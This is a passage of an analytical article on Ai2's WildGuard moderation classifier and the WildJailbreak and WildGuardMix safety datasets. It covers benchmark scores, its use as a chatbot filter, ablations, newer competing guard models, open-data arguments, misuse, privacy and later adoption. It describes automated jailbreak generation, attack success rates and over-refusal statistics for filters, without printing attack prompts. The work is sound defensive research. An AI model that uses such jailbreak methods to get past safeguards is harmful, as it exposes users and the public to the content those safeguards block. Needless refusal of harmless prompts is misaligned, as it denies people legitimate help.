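| Harmful prompts, all | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| Harmful prompts, adversarial only | 85.5 | 81.6 | 74.5 |
| Harmful responses | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Refusals | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 |

WildGuard was roughly level with GPT-4 at detecting harmful prompts, slightly behind on harmful responses and clearly behind on refusals. The differences on harmful responses mean little, because the test has only 299 of them and the raters often disagreed about them. WildGuard's improvement over earlier open models on prompts and refusals is much larger.

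The paper reports one headline gain as a relative percentage and another as a difference in points. The gain of "up to 26.4%" on refusal is relative, since WildGuard's score of 88.6 is 26.4 percent (18.5 points) higher than the 70.1 scored by the only earlier open model built to detect refusals. The 3.9 percent lead over GPT-4 on adversarial prompts is a difference in F1 points (85.5 − 81.6), or 4.8 percent in relative terms.

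On five public tests of prompt harm, WildGuard averaged 86.1 and GPT-4 averaged 84.6. WildGuard's largest lead was 5 points, on Aegis, and its training data includes prompts from the training half of that dataset. Its lead on the other four tests averaged 0.6 points. On four public tests of response harm, WildGuard averaged 82.4 and GPT-4 averaged 82.0.

The team also tested refusal detection on XSTest-Resp, a set it built from 449 human-labelled responses to prompts from XSTest, the over-refusal test. GPT-4 scored 98.1 and WildGuard 92.8. The best earlier open tool scored 74.3, only slightly better than the list of stock phrases, which scored 71.0.

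### WildGuard as a filter

Han and colleagues also used WildGuard to protect a chatbot. If WildGuard flagged either the prompt or the response as harmful, the system returned a refusal instead of the chatbot's answer. They tested this with two chatbots on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. One chatbot, Tulu 2, was easy to jailbreak, and the other, Meta's Llama 3, already had safety training. All results are percentages.

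| Filter | Tulu 2: attack success | Tulu 2: harmless prompts refused | Llama 3: attack success | Llama 3: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 |
| WildGuard | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 12.4 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | 25.7 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 32.7 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 53.1 | 0.8 | 14.2 | 8.4 |

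WildGuard blocked the most attacks and caused the fewest extra refusals. It did about as well as a version of Tulu 2 fine-tuned for safety on WildJailbreak, which had an attack success rate of 2.3 percent and refused 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts. A developer who cannot retrain a model could therefore get similar protection by running WildGuard beside it. However, the 0.4 percent figure is one prompt out of 250, so the true rate could easily be 2 percent.

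The comparison with other filters also favours WildGuard, because nearly half of its training data came from WildTeaming, the method behind the test prompts. The other filters were not trained on this data. When the team retrained WildGuard without the synthetic adversarial items, its F1 score on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, not far above the 74.5 of the best earlier open model. Most of WildGuard's lead on such prompts thus came from training on the same kind of prompt. That is a good reason to train on them, but the filter might do less well against jailbreaks of a different style.

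### What the real-user prompts contribute

In an ablation, removing the 1,888 prompts from real users, about 2 percent of the training data, cut the score on ToxicChat, a test of real users' prompts, from 70.8 to 60.5. The team reports one training run per setting, but this drop is too large to be noise. Changing the base model moved the ToxicChat score only between 70.8 and 73.8.

The real-user prompts helped mainly on OpenAI's moderation test, where removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points. Without them, scores rose from 89.4 to 90.2 on Aegis, from 98.9 to 100 on HarmBench prompts, and from 75.4 to 76.5 for response harm on WildGuardTest. These rises are small enough to be chance, so the prompts probably did no harm on those tests.

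ToxicChat also resembles the data that the team removed. Its prompts come from a chatbot demo run by LMSYS, which also released LMSYS-Chat-1M, the source of some of the 1,888 prompts. The ablation therefore shows that a small sample of real prompts helps a classifier with similar prompts from real users, but not that it improves moderation in general.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) later also found that a moderation model's scores depend on how well its training data matches the test. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, they trained the same kind of model separately on different datasets. The version trained on WildGuardMix scored 89.1 on WildGuardTest and 68.0 on ToxicChat, while the version trained on ToxicChat's training data scored 73.4 and 82.3.

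The real-user prompts helped, which is surprising because their harm labels came from OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores only 25.4 on ToxicChat. Perhaps the API misses most harm but is usually right when it flags a prompt, in which case most of the 944 prompts labelled harmful would be good examples.

The results of removing individual data sources are mixed, although Han and colleagues write that each source is essential for high performance across tasks. Without the synthetic vanilla data, the score on HarmBench prompts fell from 98.9 to 79.3, but scores rose from 70.8 to 75.3 on ToxicChat and from 88.9 to 89.8 for prompt harm on WildGuardTest. Removing the annotator-written prompts lowered the average on public tests of response harm from 82.4 to 76.4, even though that data contains no responses.

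Training one model on all three tasks also helped less consistently than the paper suggests. WildGuard beat a model trained only on response harm by 6 points on the public response tests, but it did slightly worse on the public prompt tests than a model trained only on prompt harm, averaging 86.1 against 87.0.

### Comparisons with newer models

WildGuard is still competitive on English prompts, but newer models are better at judging responses and at handling many other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports an average score of 83.6 for WildGuard on English prompt tests, between 82 and 85 for most of the newer models, and 87.1 for the paper's own model.

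Progress on WildGuardTest's prompts has nearly stopped. Islam and colleagues' model, which reasons about a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before choosing, beat WildGuard by only 0.2 points. They also list GuardReasoner-8B, another reasoning model, at 89.0. One likely cause is that raters disagreed about the right answer for some prompts, which limits how much further a model can improve.

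Alibaba's Qwen3Guard handles such disagreement with a separate "controversial" label. Its strict mode counts controversial cases as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). In the *OpenGuardrails* comparison, switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose raised its ToxicChat score from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowered its Aegis score from 91.4 to 76.0. The two tests evidently have different thresholds for harm, so no single setting does best on both. WildGuard's scores, 70.8 on ToxicChat and 89.4 on Aegis, are close to those of the strict mode.

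Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared 18 moderation models on the prompts, chains of thought and answers in exchanges with reasoning models. Three large language models supplied the correct labels by majority vote.

| TRACE (F1) | WildGuard | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| Reasoning | 59.6 | 84.3 |
| Final responses | 69.9 | 86.1 |

On this test, WildGuard missed harm more often than it raised false alarms. Its weakness on reasoning is unsurprising because its training data predates the widespread use of reasoning models. Its result on final responses is more damaging because WildGuard was built to judge responses. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 81.5.

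Requests that break specific rules are also difficult for WildGuard. It averaged 56.6 on the cases in *Poly-Guard* (2025) built around the EU AI Act, though Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail did worse, at 28.3.

Ai2 lists English as WildGuard's only language, and its results in other languages vary widely. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, WildGuard scored 93.9 in English, 17.3 in Arabic and 43.9 on average, according to the Qwen3Guard report. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 81.6 in strict mode. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), which tested Singapore's languages, WildGuard scored 78.9 in Singlish, 68.8 in Chinese, 39.0 in Malay and 2.3 in Tamil, where it missed nearly everything.

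Other tests show a smaller gap. WildGuard scored 76.6 on Polish text in *PL-Guard* (2025) and 67.5 on an adversarial version of that text. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), it scored 82.2 in English and 78.0 in Arabic. It averaged 80.1 in that comparison, while the best version of Qwen3Guard averaged 87.1. A developer working in a language other than English would have to test WildGuard on the intended kind of text.

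False alarms can also distort research that uses WildGuard as a judge. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, WildGuard wrongly marked 71 of 100 garbled outputs as unsafe, but only 5 of 200 refusals. A defence that makes a model produce nonsense could therefore seem to have failed to stop attacks. Adding simple rules to catch garbled text removed those errors, and the combination performed best overall among the judges tested, though false alarms on refusals rose from 5 to 26.

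## The case for open safety data from real users

Ai2 released WildJailbreak and WildGuard together in June 2024 as part of the Ai2 Safety Toolkit, which also included WildGuardMix, two Llama 2 models trained on WildJailbreak, the code and a suite of safety tests. In the release announcement, *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, Dziri (2024) warned that economic and military pressures would probably advance AI faster than safety work could keep up. Nouha Dziri also co-wrote the WildTeaming and WildGuard papers, and argued in all three that researchers need safety data they can inspect and that some of it should come from real users.

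### What the papers test and what they assert

Jiang and colleagues write that developers of leading models kept their safety training data closed even when they published the weights. They offer no survey of developers, but Han and colleagues give some evidence from moderation models. Only two of the eight earlier open-weight moderation models they compared came with training data. Some safety data was already public, including attacks that Anthropic had collected from hired testers, and WildGuardMix reuses part of it. Researchers still lacked a large training set of disguised requests, both harmful and harmless.

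Another argument for open data is that outsiders cannot study which data makes models safe when companies keep it closed. That is true of any particular company's model, but outsiders could already run small experiments of their own. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study that used at most 2,000 safety examples and 20,000 general ones, while theirs used 200,000 and 300,000. The older data also had too few adversarial prompts to show that a model trained on harmful ones also needs harmless ones to prevent over-refusal.

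Han and colleagues call moderation through a company's interface "costly and non-static", where "non-static" means that the company can change the model behind it. Their paper gives no price per label and does not compare an interface's labels at two dates. Running a 7-billion-parameter model also costs money, so the saving depends on how much text a developer has to check. The point about change is stronger, because anyone with a copy of WildGuard's weights can repeat an old measurement with the same model. Han and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4, which protects against silent updates only for as long as OpenAI offers that version.

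The remaining claim is that real users try things hired testers do not. Jiang and colleagues found tactics in the chat logs that earlier work had not systematically documented, such as presenting a harmful request as humour. They also found more tactics per prompt than in older safety data, though the way they selected the user prompts exaggerates the gap.

Neither paper shows that WildJailbreak was effective because its tactics came from real users. To test that, the team would have had to train a second model on data that differed only in the source of the tactics, such as hired testers or GPT-4's own suggestions. The older public data they compared with WildJailbreak differed from it in several ways. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the older data did badly because its developers had designed it for preference training, where the better of two responses can still be poor. The closest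 test is the WildGuard experiment that removed the real-user prompts, but the large benefit from including them was on a test of similar prompts. Dziri's conclusion that the results support the "critical importance" of real users' conversations therefore goes further than the experiments justify.

### Misuse and access

A collection of jailbreaks can help attackers as well as defenders. Jiang and colleagues argue that the marginal risk (the risk beyond what attackers could already do) is "far outweighed" by the benefit to safety research, but they measure neither the risk nor the benefit.

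Releasing the data is easier to defend because the tactics came from chat logs that were already public, and the responses to WildJailbreak's harmful prompts are refusals, which don't supply the information requested. But the released code adds to what was public, because it automatically combines the tactics into new attacks.

WildGuardMix carries a different risk because it contains harmful answers, which a classifier needs as training examples to learn to recognise them. Its training data pairs 10,551 harmful prompts with answers meant to comply. Most of the models that wrote those answers had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which probably limits how useful the answers are to an attacker.

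Jiang and colleagues planned to put WildJailbreak behind a content warning and limit access to researchers who gave a valid justification. Han and colleagues planned to require a terms agreement for access to WildGuardMix.

Ai2 places few conditions on access to the models. To download WildGuard, a user gives a name, organisation, location, email address and intended use, accepts Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines and ticks a box promising to use the model only for research. Ai2 then grants access automatically, without first reviewing the stated purpose. Ai2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak* describes the same procedure for a model trained on the dataset. Both models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use even though WildGuard's form requires a promise to use the model only for research.

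Ai2's *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024) make the guidelines binding on users of its services and allow it to suspend people who break them, but suspension does not delete copies they have already downloaded. Ai2 also later published prompts from both datasets in the training data for its Tulu 3 models. An access form like this records who asked for the data and may discourage casual misuse, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

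### Privacy and consent

The two chat logs behind the toolkit were collected with different forms of consent. WildChat's creators offered free access to ChatGPT to people who explicitly agreed to have their conversations collected. The published WildChat logs include the user's state or country and a hashed (scrambled) IP address, which can link conversations from the same address. LMSYS relied on its chatbot website's terms of use and tried to remove conversations containing personal information before publishing LMSYS-Chat-1M. Neither procedure could obtain consent from other people whom users mentioned.

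Ai2 excluded ShareGPT, a widely used collection of ChatGPT conversations, from *Tulu 3* because the users who had shared the conversations online had not agreed to their release or use in training. It used WildChat instead and removed the part of another dataset that drew on ShareGPT.

Still, agreeing to terms before a chat is a weak form of consent. Ai2's own terms, which are separate from WildChat's, give it a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to what users submit. Ai2 may train models on that text unless it says otherwise, and for some services it states that it may publish conversations for research. Someone who accepts such terms and later regrets a message can do little about it. The problem may be worse for safety data, because researchers look for conversations that a moderation service has flagged, which are likely to include some that users would least like others to read.

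The two datasets expose users to different degrees. WildJailbreak's prompts are synthetic and take only descriptions of tactics from the logs. WildGuardMix contains 1,888 prompts that people typed, half of them labelled harmful. WildJailbreak's approach is therefore better for privacy, but its prompts are somewhat less realistic.

### Keeping up with new attacks

A fixed collection becomes less useful as models learn to resist it and attackers change their methods. In a 2026 experiment by Gupta and colleagues, more than half of the harmful prompts sampled from WildJailbreak never succeeded against a Llama 3 model. WildJailbreak also had gaps from the start. WildTeaming drew its tactics from single-turn conversations, and Ai2 warns that the model trained on WildJailbreak can still be jailbroken, especially in other languages and over several turns.

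Jiang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They criticise safety tests that stay the same while models improve, and call for methods that evolve. Others could apply the WildTeaming procedure to newer logs, but only if users are willing to share new conversations.

Other researchers have built the updating into training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, train a model called the Defender in repeated rounds against an automated opponent that searches for new jailbreaks. The opponent succeeded in 73 percent of attempts against an existing defended model after its first round of training, and in 7 percent against the final Defender. The self-play method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues is similar, but a single model plays both sides.

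These defences need no new chat logs, so they also avoid the privacy problem. But the 7 percent measures resistance to the opponent the Defender trained against, and people may come up with jailbreaks that the opponent does not produce. Real users' conversations would still be valuable for checking this.

A fixed dataset can also be the starting point for a method that keeps improving a model. *ReSI* (2026) describes one such recursive method, which uses safety training prompts from WildJailbreak. The tests included 2,000 other WildJailbreak prompts, classed in the paper as similar to the training data, and 159 cases that measure safety against adaptive attacks.

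### Use in Ai2's later models

Ai2's reports show that both datasets became a regular part of its training. The table lists how many prompts each stage used.

| Model and stage | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, fine-tuning | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Tulu 3, preference training | 26,356 | 26,356 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, fine-tuning | 41,100 | 38,315 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, fine-tuning | 40,002 | 36,673 |
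| Olmo 3 Think, preference training | 5,616 | 5,338 |

The two datasets supplied about a tenth of Tulu 3's fine-tuning prompts and nine tenths of those meant for safety. When the developers removed all the safety data from the 8-billion-parameter model's training, its average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7.

Later developers kept the prompts but replaced many of the responses. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rewrote responses from weaker models, including those in WildGuardMix. For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3*, DeepSeek R1 wrote new answers with chains of thought. Because the data is open, developers can update the responses without collecting new prompts, which partly answers the objection about ageing.

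Tulu 3 also allows a better comparison of open and closed safety data than the 2024 papers could make. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained on open data, such as Tulu 2 and Vicuna, were easier to jailbreak than Llama 3 and GPT-4, whose data was closed, but those models differed in much more than their safety data. Tulu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same pretrained models, so only the later training differs.

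Two of the six safety tests use prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which gives Tulu 3 an advantage. On the other four, the final 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 averages about 84 and Meta's model about 75. At 70 billion parameters, the averages are about 86 and 80, although Meta's model is clearly better on the DAN jailbreaks (80.0 against 67.7). These results suggest that open data can produce a model at least as good at refusing harmful requests as one trained on a large company's private data. They cannot show how much of the difference comes from the safety data, because the rest of the later training differed too.

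The scoring also calls for some caution because WildGuard judged the responses in all six tests, and Tulu 3 had trained on the same prompts as WildGuard. The developers removed training examples that overlapped with the tests, about 1 percent of each dataset. They kept some tests of other skills unseen during development, but no safety tests. Ai2 used WildGuard again for Olmo 3's safety tests, so if it consistently misclassifies a certain kind of response, Ai2 could repeat the error from one model to the next without noticing.

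### Use outside Ai2

Other organisations use the releases mainly to build and test moderation tools. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a moderation model, includes WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix in its adversarial-prompt tests. The systems it compares have F1 scores between 0.01 and 0.96 on WildJailbreak and no higher than 0.76 on WildGuardMix. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trains classifiers on 36,000 examples from each dataset. It pools WildGuardMix's training and test examples and splits them again, so its scores are not comparable with published results on WildGuardTest.

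Software developers can also use WildGuard through its official Python package, which includes an example that runs it as a filter for another model. Mozilla.ai's documentation lists WildGuard among the models available through the any-guardrail library. If the library can't read WildGuard's verdict on a response, it treats the response as unsafe.

WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak are now so widely used that researchers train on one and test on the other, which can inflate results. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that both datasets draw on WildChat, so a detector trained on WildGuardMix may score well on WildJailbreak because it recognises the style. To check for this, the study tested its detector on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share little wording with WildGuardMix and use attack strategies absent from it. The detector did only modestly worse on these prompts, so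 familiarity explained little of its success. Outsiders could not have run this check if either dataset had been closed.

### Whether large developers followed

Safety models are released openly more often than the data used to train them. Nvidia was already an exception in 2024, having released the data behind its Aegis filters, one of the two open datasets in Han and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI later worked with ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, to release the model gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the model as a core component of OpenAI's safety systems.

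This partly answers the complaint about interfaces, since developers can run gpt-oss-safeguard themselves and keep the same version. It is less useful for studying safety training. Researchers can test the model's judgments, but they cannot tell from the weights which examples it was trained on, or what would change if OpenAI had left some of them out.
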